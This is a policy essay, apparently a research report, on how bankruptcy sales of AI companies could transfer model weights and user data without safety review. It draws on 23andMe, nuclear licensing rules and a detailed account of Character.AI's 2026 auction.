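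The programme restricts the data itself, so it applies whether or not the buyer also acquires a business. CFIUS has more trouble when only files are sold. The programme covers personal data rather than weights. A similar rule for weights would help, but the existing programme does not stop a careless American buyer. Klein was unsure whether the companies' checks would catch front companies. He also warned that a foreign intelligence service that could not buy the data might steal it.

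TTAM also agreed to keep customers' rights to delete their data and leave research permanently, to set up a privacy advisory board, and not to share personal information with insurers. According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025), it agreed not to share customer data with anyone connected to the listed foreign countries. Any later buyer of the genetic data must adopt TTAM's privacy commitments, and Missouri can ask for reports on its privacy practices.

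The states had some bargaining power because their laws gave them a plausible case and delay was expensive for 23andMe, which was paying 14% interest on its bankruptcy loan. A state that objected to a sale of model weights would have much less bargaining power unless it had already passed a law restricting such sales.

23andMe had also told customers that its privacy statement would apply to their information under a new owner. FTC chairman Ferguson wrote that such promises had to be kept, according to The Record. An AI lab's safety policy could make a similar promise about its weights, but the FTC would need to show that the lab made the promise to consumers and not just to investors or the public at large.

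TTAM's conditions may reflect this particular buyer more than the law. Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy*, warn that such sales will happen again and that existing laws do not fully protect genetic data from misuse. If Regeneron had not bid, or Wojcicki had not wanted her company back, the court might have had less reassuring offers.

Weights and genetic data are both files, so a court can attach similar conditions to their sale. But 23andMe's customers could delete their own records before the sale, whereas people who might be hurt by a cyberattack can't remove a model's hacking ability. The customers were also easy to identify, and state attorneys general argued on their behalf. A model's future victims could be anyone, and most would not know about the auction.

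### Builder.ai, 2025

Builder.ai was once valued at about $1.5 billion. It filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025 after creditors seized most of its cash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). The company had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300%.

Morgan Lewis wrote that the Builder.ai case "did little to advance the state of the law" on AI assets because it was mostly about the company's failure and alleged exaggerations. BusinessCloud (2025) amended an article to include founder Sachin Dev Duggal's denial that the company's neural network, Natasha, involved little or no automation. It is unclear whether Builder.ai had any model weights valuable enough to contest.

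Builder.ai's collapse shows how quickly an AI company can lose the means to look after its systems. The company owed Amazon's cloud service $88 million in overdue bills and had negotiated a 50% discount and a payment plan. Its chief executive said a lender's demand for full repayment had put the company in breach of that plan, Silicon Canals reported. He also said the company would handle its intellectual property and data obligations properly, but gave no details in that statement. If an AI laboratory were in the same position, its cloud provider might hold the weights and also be one of its largest unpaid creditors.

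Two months after the US filing, Builder.ai had not appointed administrators in Britain. About 200 former employees could not claim government redundancy support because they had no case number. In principle, the US bankruptcy estate includes property abroad, but a British official worried about a model on a local server might have struggled to find anyone responsible for it.

### Radioactive material

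When a company that holds dangerous material goes bankrupt, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not let creditors choose the next holder. Its rules for byproduct material, a class of radioactive material used in medicine and industry, are in eCFR's *Terms and conditions of licenses*, the government's online text of the regulation.

A company with a specific licence must notify the NRC in writing immediately after it files for bankruptcy or a creditor files a petition against it. The duty also applies if the company's parent or an affiliate goes bankrupt. The notice must name the court and give the filing date.

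The NRC must consent in writing to any transfer of the licence, even an involuntary one. An application must identify the proposed holder and give its technical and financial qualifications. The rule also covers indirect transfers through a change of control, so a company could not avoid it by selling a subsidiary, the way 23andMe avoided the state privacy laws. It applies to American buyers as well.

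Under the NRC's separate rule for stored nuclear fuel, published by FindLaw, a court order can serve as evidence of someone's right to possess the fuel, but the licensing requirements still apply. A judge can therefore decide who owns the fuel without deciding who is fit to hold it. The same division would make sense for a frontier model, because bankruptcy judges know about creditors and sales but generally not about securing weights.

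The reporting rule exists because trustees and creditors often "unknowingly take possession of radioactive material" when they seize assets, according to the NRC's *Licensee Bankruptcy and/or Change of Control* (2009), a notice to licence holders. The agency sometimes inspects the site after a bankruptcy to make sure the material is safe.

These rules do not always work. The NRC often first learns of a company's financial trouble when the company stops paying its fees, and inspectors have arrived to find sites shut down or abandoned. But the agency at least knows whom it has licensed and where to look. Congress would have to create a register of dangerous models before a rule on reporting bankruptcies could do much to protect model weights.

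### The Reedley warehouse

In December 2022, officers in Reedley, California, accidentally found a warehouse where people were working with thousands of vials of biological substances, according to the Washington Free Beacon's account of a congressional investigation.

The stock had belonged to Universal Meditech, a company formerly based in nearby Fresno. When the company failed, the stock reportedly passed to a creditor, Prestige Biotech, which moved it to Reedley. The House Oversight Committee (2023) named both companies in a letter to the federal health department and asked for records of an inspection by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The inspection took place on 2–4 May 2023, more than four months after the discovery.

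Nobody knows exactly how dangerous the stock was. The CDC refused local officials' request to take and identify unlabelled frozen samples, according to *US Representatives unveil illegal Reedley lab investigation report*, from Rep. Jim Costa's office. The South China Morning Post quotes the House committee's complaint that this made it impossible to fully assess the risk. Investigators reported a refrigerator labelled "Ebola", which the CDC had failed to find. The label is weak evidence of what was inside, and local officials had to arrange for its destruction.

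The committee also reported that the owner, Jia Bei Zhu, had received unexplained transfers of up to $2 million from Chinese banks. Some politicians described links to the Chinese government, but the local public radio station KVPR (2023) reported that the committee had not made a direct connection.

Whatever Zhu's intentions, a creditor could plausibly take over a failed AI company's weights in the same way, by accepting its servers in place of payment without knowing or caring what was on them. The weights would be harder to find than the warehouse, because a drive in an office needs no mice, freezers or visible laboratory staff. If an official did find the drive, destroying it would remove only that copy.

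### What the seller still has afterwards

A123 no longer had its plants once Wanxiang took them over. Similarly, a company that hands over its radioactive material no longer has it, and an inspector can visit the old site to check. When a government approves the recipient of assets like these, it also largely settles who holds them.

After model weights are sold, the estate, its cloud host and any licensee may still have copies, so a rule modelled on the NRC's would have to cover them as well as the buyer.

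23andMe held both physical samples and digital data. It could destroy a customer's saliva sample and be sure that sample was gone. But the hackers who copied data in 2023 could keep it even if the customer later deleted their account, and TTAM's promises did not affect those copies.

But the sale did not require another copy of the genetic data. The same limited group of employees would continue to hold it, and only the ownership of the business would change. The arrangement that avoided the states' consent laws was therefore also fairly good for keeping the data secure. For the same reason, selling a bankrupt AI laboratory whole, with its servers and security staff, may be safer than transferring only its weights to a buyer, provided that someone has the power to examine the new owner.

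## The Character.AI bankruptcy, October to December 2026

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware and asked the court to let it sell or license nearly everything it owned, including its models and their weights.

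Judge Brendan Shannon is overseeing the case (No. 26-11603). He plans to hear arguments about the sale on 7 and 8 December. As of 6 December, he had not approved either deal before him.

### Losses, lawsuits and 28 possible buyers

After Google hired its founders in 2024, Character.AI turned to open-weight models, which it could download and adapt without paying for the original training. It still lost $8 million to $9 million a month.

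Character.AI also faced lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The case was settled in October 2026, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that had presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

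The company had been looking for a buyer or investor for more than a year. A bank it hired in August 2025 approached about 28 parties, who liked the product but thought the risk from lawsuits and regulators was too great. The company received only one proposal and could not use it. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Adam Dunayer, the banker who took over in September 2026, gave this account to the court. He was trying to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough, so he had a reason to stress how thorough the earlier search had been.

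The lawsuits may have put off the buyers that regulators would prefer. Unlike a newly formed company, a large one has a reputation to lose and enough money to be worth suing. A frontier laboratory that failed after a serious accident might have the same trouble attracting careful bidders.

### Disney hires the staff and bids for a licence

Disney avoided most of this risk by not buying the company. Under an agreement dated 13 October, it would pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain of the company's legal claims. It had paid $7.5 million of this before the bankruptcy.

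Disney also hired most of the staff. Of the 86 full-time employees Character.AI had at the end of September, 66 had accepted jobs at Disney by the day after the filing, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). This was in effect another licence-and-hire deal, like the four in 2024. Disney needed the court's approval for the licence but not for the hiring.

State attorneys general complained that Disney would keep Character.AI's employees and former chief executive even if someone outbid it (Rijo, 2026, *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*). A rival could therefore pay more than Disney for the same licence but get hardly anyone who understood the technology.

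Character.AI had 18 employees left and expected only eight to stay through the case. Six of the 18 worked on keeping the platform safe for users, which is probably a different job from protecting the weights from theft. The company could still pay its bills, with about $59.4 million in the bank, enough for roughly seven months at the earlier rate of loss.

It is unclear whether Disney's licence entitles it to the weight files. Disney may not need them, since it has the staff and can download open-weight models itself. But the licence is perpetual, so whoever buys the models will have to share at least some of the technology with Disney indefinitely.

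Disney did not want the app, and Character.AI told the court that it would probably shut down after a sale. Without a second buyer, the app would have closed and the remaining staff would have had to decide what to do with the models. They might have erased them or stopped paying for the servers.

### The states lose the first argument

On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that Character.AI had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale must address. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was a warning, not yet a formal objection. According to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026), the states wanted any buyer to respect the privacy choices users had already made.

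They formally objected to the bidding rules on 23 October. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's watchdog for bankruptcy cases, also objected. More states joined later, bringing the total to 40 plus the District of Columbia.

At a hearing on 30 October, Shannon indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the sale rules. Disney remained the stalking-horse bidder and kept a $700,000 break-up fee, and rival bidders had to offer at least $21.7 million, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026). The auction moved back by about a week, to 1 December.

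The final rules dropped a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. The company could have used that paragraph to argue that a creditor who never read the notice had agreed to a sale free and clear of the creditor's interest.

Shannon approved the rules on 4 November. On 5 November the company filed a standard contract for everything Disney had left out and posted the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which invited bids for any of its assets by noon on 24 November. The contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). It also prevented a buyer from treating an investigation by a state attorney general as a serious problem with what it was buying.

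### A buyer formed the day before

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware the day before, as the stalking-horse bidder for everything outside Disney's licence, at $10 million in cash plus certain liabilities.

A court notice described by Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* listed the assets as the website and apps, all AI models and weights, users' account details and chats, the brand, nine patents and the accounts through which Character.AI earned money from advertising. The notice did not name the owners of Smirks and Pangs. Under its terms, that new company would receive $350,000 if another bidder won.

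Under the bidding rules, the choice of opening bidder would have taken effect without a hearing if nobody objected by the evening of 18 November. A company could therefore have become the opening bidder for an AI company's weights five days after it was formed, without a judge questioning it.

As the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs would still have had to win the auction and get the judge's approval. But if nobody else had bid, it would have gone to the sale hearing as the only candidate. A judge at that stage must weigh the known buyer against the cost of restarting the sale while the company loses money and its last employees look for other jobs.

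### What the buyer did and did not promise

Character.AI signed its contract with Smirks and Pangs on 16 November. Unlike the standard version, it contained assurances about users' privacy consents, age checks, children and the company's dealings with state attorneys general, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

These assurances offered little protection. Character.AI gave them to the buyer about what it was selling, so they did not bind the buyer to treat users in any particular way. They also lapsed at closing, which is common in bankruptcy sales because the estate wants to pay its creditors without the risk that the buyer will later ask for some of the money back. If the buyer found out in January that the company had misdescribed its consents, the buyer would normally have no claim.

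Smirks and Pangs made no commitment in the contract about privacy or safety after closing, whereas TTAM made some promises of that kind when it bought 23andMe.

The contract also required the judge's order to let users' chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order had to find that the buyer was not liable for users' interactions with Character.AI before the sale, and it could not impose obligations that the buyer had not accepted.

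Protection from past claims is a normal part of a free-and-clear sale, and Smirks and Pangs had nothing to do with those conversations.

The ban on unwanted obligations is more of a problem for safety. Shannon can refuse such an order, but the buyer could then presumably withdraw. A judge who wanted a buyer to store a dangerous model securely would likewise have to either add the condition and risk losing the sale or approve the sale without it. He would be in a much stronger position if there were another acceptable bidder.

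### The name behind the buyer

On 19 November Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the name of the buyer's financial backer secret. It argued that the name was commercially sensitive and that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy and damage its ability to compete in AI, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The company said it understood that transparency was important in bankruptcy and had withheld only what it thought necessary.

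This argument is weak. A business may well have good reasons to keep its plans confidential, but a court should at least be able to find out who is taking over millions of private conversations.

In the week before the auction, Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, on condition that Character.AI name the people behind it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Octave Fund I, a venture fund the firm manages, owns all of Smirks and Pangs.

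The disclosure gave state officials a firm to investigate and let other creditors check the company's statement that the buyer had no connection to it beyond the contract. It also reduced the chance that the buyer was a front for a criminal.

The name of a venture fund's manager does not identify the fund's investors. The November contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would see, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Foreign investors with a passive stake in an American fund would probably not trigger a CFIUS review.

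There is also no public sign that Shannon examined how Octave would store the weights or who would maintain them. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer, though it may hire others. A week after the disclosure, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) still called the buyer a mystery company.

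### What 42 attorneys general objected to

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia then objected to the sale to Smirks and Pangs. The docket list in Jones dates their filing to 20 November, but Illinois dates it to Monday 23 November. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that they had also objected to Disney's licence.

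The main concern was users' chats. Character.AI had more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors. Users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat was linked to a profile, an IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score.

The company had promised in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow that policy or delete anyone's data on request. It could also pass the data to a new owner without telling the users, the states or the court. The attorneys general argued that bankruptcy did not excuse the company from state privacy law, or from the federal law that requires a parent's permission before a company shares information about a child under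 13.

The states may have a stronger case against Character.AI than they had against 23andMe, because Character.AI is selling the data directly. 23andMe avoided the state consent laws by selling a subsidiary.

The attorneys general also complained that Character.AI had told bidders, but not the court, the states or its users, about its safety failures and likely legal trouble. Sellers normally show serious bidders confidential records, and bidders would not pay much without them. But if a laboratory did the same when selling a more capable model, the bidders might see tests of what the model could do while the judge choosing the buyer did not.

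They asked Shannon to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder and refuse its $350,000 fee. They also wanted him to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale, together with the models trained on that data.

### Orders to destroy models

The request to exclude models was the only part of the dispute that directly concerned the weights. Deleting a conversation does not remove it from a model already trained on it. As Jones explains, a model can retain personal information from its training data, and people can sometimes extract that information.

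Character.AI acknowledges in its training disclosure that it uses people's interactions to train its models. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company trained them on personal and emotional disclosures from minors, without getting verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13. No court appears to have ruled on the allegation.

The attorneys general cited two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had made companies destroy models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC ordered the company to destroy models and algorithms built with users' biometric information.

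The other case concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which made a weight-management app for children. The FTC alleged that they had collected information from children under 13 without proper parental permission. In 2022 they had to destroy the specified data and any models or algorithms built with personal information collected from those children through the programme.

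These orders require companies to destroy the model as well as the data because a company that had to delete only the data could break the law, train a model and keep most of the benefit.

The Consumer Federation of America raised the same remedy in a letter to the judge, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026). The federation and another consumer group had earlier tested Character.AI's therapist chatbots, and during testing one of them promised that anything a user shared would stay "just between you and me".

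The FTC cases are useful but limited precedents. Both were settlements, so no judge had to rule on whether the FTC could have imposed the orders without the companies' consent. Each also involved the company that had collected the data, outside bankruptcy, with no buyer and no creditors hoping to be paid from a sale. Shannon would also need some basis for finding that Character.AI had obtained its training data unlawfully, and a two-day sale hearing leaves little time to decide that.

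The affected models may also be hard to separate from the rest. If the company trained all its recent models partly on users' chats, excluding the affected models would leave the buyer with no recent ones. The company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records showing, in material respects, where the transferred training data for each model came from and which consents applied. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone has reviewed those records.

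Losing the models might be less damaging than it sounds, because a buyer could download open-weight models again and adapt them without the disputed chats. That would take time and money, and users might notice changes in their characters, but it would be far cheaper than training a large model from scratch. A frontier laboratory would have no such substitute, so its creditors would fight the same order much harder.

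Excluding a model from a sale does not destroy it. The model would stay with the bankrupt company, which had expected to have eight employees left, and someone would have to erase it or keep paying to guard it. If Google or Disney held a copy under its own licence, the exclusion would not remove that copy.

The FTC's power to order a model destroyed depends on how the company got its data, not on what the model can do. That power can cover a harmless photo-sorting model, but it may not cover a model that is excellent at breaking into computer networks if the developer had the right to use all its training data.

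### The privacy ombudsman

On 18 November the US Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman. She had 13 days before the auction and 19 before the sale hearing. Neil Richards, the ombudsman in the 23andMe case, had about six weeks to write his report.

Thomson could reasonably argue that her advice on personal data should cover the models if people can extract users' information from them. Beyond that, she has no obvious reason to advise on how well the buyer would protect the weights from theft.

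The short timetable was one of Jones's main complaints. He accepted that a court would want to sell the assets before they lost value, but thought the court first had to establish how the company had built its models and whether they should be sold at all. Each week of delay would have cost the company money, but it had $59.4 million in the bank at the start of the case and could probably have afforded a few more weeks.

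### The auction and the company's reply

Character.AI announced the auction results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the buyer and seller valued the rest at more than $7 million. Disney won its licence at the original price.

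| | Disney | Smirks and Pangs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it would get | A non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some intellectual property, and certain claims | The brand, website, apps and AI models, with users' accounts except those of under-18s |
| Opening bid | $20 million | $10 million in cash, plus certain liabilities |
| Winning bid | $20 million | $24.7 million in cash; over $32 million in all |
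| Fee if outbid | $700,000 | $350,000 proposed |
| Staff | 66 had accepted jobs by 13 October | Had to hire only the company's top lawyer under the November contract |
| Model weights | Unclear whether it would receive the files | Would own the company's models and weights |

The auction helped creditors, since the cash offered for the platform rose to almost two and a half times the opening bid. Another bidder evidently pushed Smirks and Pangs to offer more. Character.AI named Immersive Holdings LLC as the backup bidder, entitled to buy the platform if the first sale fell through. The announcement did not identify Immersive's owners, so if Smirks and Pangs dropped out, the court might have to look into who was buying the platform all over again.

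The company also told its critics that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would continue to run the platform, and the chats would move with it so people could still reach their accounts and characters. Accounts belonging to users under 18, and any data associated with them, would not transfer. The company said the buyer was committed to maintaining high standards of safety and privacy.

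The exclusion of minors' accounts is a real concession, because the November asset list, as publicly reported, covered users' chats with no such exception. The states' objection probably contributed to the change, though the company did not say so.

It does not give the states everything they wanted. They asked the court to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but the company promised to exclude the accounts of under-18 users. Someone who used the app at 16 and is now 19 may not count as an under-18 user. The exclusion could also miss children who gave a false age when they registered, unless the company's age checks caught them.

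The announcement listed the company's AI models among the assets going to Smirks and Pangs without qualification, so it did not exclude models trained on minors' chats either. The buyer could therefore still receive a model shaped by the conversations of a child whose account is not transferred.

The buyer's commitment to safety would be worth more in the contract or the court's order than in a blog post. The contract's terms may have changed during the auction, since the price did, and Shannon could still ask for binding promises at the hearing. The backup bidder gives him more freedom to do so than he would have had in November. The company hopes to complete both deals around 31 December.

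### Whether anyone raised the danger of the models

The attorneys general argued that Character.AI's chatbots were dangerous. In their November filing, they wrote that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" required by state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots. This is close to saying that an unsafe AI product should not be transferred unless its new owner accepts certain duties.

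But they were talking about danger to the people using the app, particularly children. If a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, his family can complain, and state officials can sue the new operator if it breaks their laws. Someone who wanted to use a model for a cyberattack could run it in private, with no customers to complain.

Nobody appears to have raised that second kind of danger in the case. In the public objections, nobody discusses whether the models could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. The attorneys general, Consumer Federation of America and Jones also do not appear to have asked whether someone could steal the weights from Smirks and Pangs, or how Character.AI would prove it had erased its own copies after the sale.

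It made sense for the objectors to concentrate on the chats rather than the weights. Character.AI's models were not frontier models, and its newer ones started from weights that anyone can download. Even if Shannon refused every bidder, a criminal could still get a similar or better model for free. The chats existed nowhere else in that form.

If the models had been much more capable, some people in the case might have warned of the danger, and federal officials might have intervened, but bankruptcy law would not have required any of them to do so.

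Smirks and Pangs expects to receive the weights on 31 December, 48 days after it was formed. The court has learned which investment firm is behind it only because the judge insisted.

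## How likely a frontier laboratory's failure is, and how long its weights stay ahead

Anyone can download models as good as Character.AI's, so its auction put little dangerous capability on the market. An auction of a leading developer's weights would matter much more. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looks close to bankruptcy in December 2026, but both plan to spend far more than they earn.

### Anthropic's commitments

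Anthropic roughly covers its running costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, which it blamed mainly on the high price of computing power bought on short contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans the lender can exchange for shares).

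At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's operating loss would take more than 60 years to use up its $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit. The larger risk is its $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

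Only $70 billion of the commitments falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic could probably pay that even if its growth stopped. If the remaining $825 billion fell due evenly over ten years, the company would owe about $83 billion a year, which is more than its current annualized revenue of $68 billion, even before other costs. It therefore has to keep growing, though much more slowly than last quarter's 47%.

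### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), but it lost $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). These loss figures probably leave out some costs, since The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* puts the second-quarter operating loss at $12.3 billion, including share-based pay.

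OpenAI therefore depends on new money. In November it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock-market listing until 2027. At that valuation, selling 4% of the company would bring in $50 billion, enough to cover losses of $10.9 billion a quarter for a little over a year. If the valuation halved, OpenAI would have to sell about 8% to raise the same amount.

A fall of that size is possible. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. OpenAI had also unsettled investors in October, when it said its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier.

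OpenAI can scale back its computing plans, however. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 OpenAI had $1.4 trillion of computing commitments over eight years. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's 2025 Financial Leak Shows $34B in Spending Against $13B Revenue* reports that the company has since told investors it aims to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the cut may be smaller than it looks. Feedbagel also lists an analyst's prediction that OpenAI could run out of cash by mid-2027, though presumably only if investors stopped funding it.

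Both companies also face pressure on prices. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes a price war with Chinese competitors, some of whose models are nearly as good. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, discuss the fear that cheap open-weight models will turn AI into a commodity, which they think would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins.

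It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has pledged its weights to a lender, just as it is unclear whether SpaceX has pledged the Grok weights. A lender with such a pledge could use the debt it is owed to bid for the weights in an auction.

### Who would buy, and who would be owed money

A leading laboratory in financial trouble would probably find a buyer before it filed for bankruptcy. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and sells products built on its models. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Each of these companies would have good reason to rescue its partner, because the partner's failure would hurt its own business. All three already employ large security teams.

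Competition authorities might object to such a purchase because it would give one of the largest technology companies even more of the market. During a long review, the laboratory could run out of cash and go bankrupt. The government might prefer to rescue the laboratory itself. OpenAI's finance chief suggested a government guarantee for AI financing in November 2025 but later modified her comments, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*.

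If a laboratory did go bankrupt, cloud companies would probably be among its largest creditors. OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $17.2 billion in 2025 for cloud services and research support, according to Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. That was more than OpenAI's revenue for the year, about $13 billion. A bankrupt laboratory could also reject its long computing contracts, and the suppliers would then claim damages, minus whatever they could earn by renting the chips to someone else.

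Many of these creditors already host the weights, as Microsoft has done for OpenAI. Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* reports that Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If Anthropic runs Claude there, SpaceX, which owns Grok, has physical custody of a competitor's weights.

A host cannot seize the weights during the bankruptcy, but it can bid for them. If it won, the weights might not have to move, and no new company would receive a copy. That would be safer than a sale to an outside buyer, although an unpaid host might spend less on guarding the machines before the sale.

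A bankruptcy auction of Anthropic or OpenAI in 2027 therefore looks unlikely, and a sale to an unknown company looks even less likely, given the price. The early 2030s are harder to predict, because much more of the spending may fall due then. Smaller developers are more worrying, because one with a good model, no rich partner and a few months' cash could fail without anyone rescuing it, and a modest investment fund could afford its weights. The winning bid for Character.AI's platform included only $24.7 million in cash.

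### How far behind the free models are

A buyer's weights are most dangerous while nobody can download anything equally capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates how long that period lasts for general ability. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day that a publicly available closed model scored as well or better. The scores come from the Progress Index, a combined measure by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

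The gaps range from about two to six months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on the index, was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

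The research group Epoch AI finds a longer average gap of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests (*Open-weight models*). The gap is longer still in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch's index of hacking skill. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place this between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

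The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result in July with its own tests. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on short tasks, an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it. It was up to seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps by itself. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had caught up somewhat.

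### An 80-day sale

Character.AI's bankruptcy should take 80 days, from the filing on 12 October to the planned closing on 31 December. If a frontier laboratory released its best model on the day it filed, and its sale took equally long, the buyer would receive the weights 80 days after the model's release. The table shows how much of the model's lead would remain by then, counting a month as about 30.4 days.

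| Measure of the gap | Days until a free model matches it | Lead left for the buyer after 80 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap when its weights came out | 64 | None; the free model arrives 16 days before the sale closes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap on 3 December | 93 | 13 days |
| Epoch AI's general average | About 122 | About 42 days |
| AISI's cybersecurity estimate, July | About 122 to 213 | About 42 to 133 days |
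| Epoch AI's cybersecurity estimate | About 183 to 213 | About 103 to 133 days |

The buyer's lead over models anyone can download would last a few weeks at most in general ability, but could last more than four months in hacking.

The lead would usually be shorter, because a failing company's best model will often be several months old when the company files. A model that was three months old at filing would be 170 days old at closing. It would then have no lead on the general measures and a lead of two to six weeks on Epoch's cybersecurity estimate. A large laboratory's case would probably also take longer than Character.AI's. 23andMe's case took about four months, and it was a much simpler business.

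Creditors, however, would want to sell the weights quickly, while the model was still ahead of its competitors, because the weights lose commercial value as free models catch up. The model would also be most useful to an attacker at that time.

### Why the averages mislead

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. If the company had filed for bankruptcy that day, an 80-day sale would have closed on 20 November, more than two weeks after the free Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1's score.

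Claude Mythos Preview is a more specialised case. Anthropic announced it in April and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. If an 80-day sale had begun then, the buyer would have had the weights by mid-July at the latest. Three months later, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's cybersecurity index, though a different test might have shown a smaller gap. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete cyberattacks without help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

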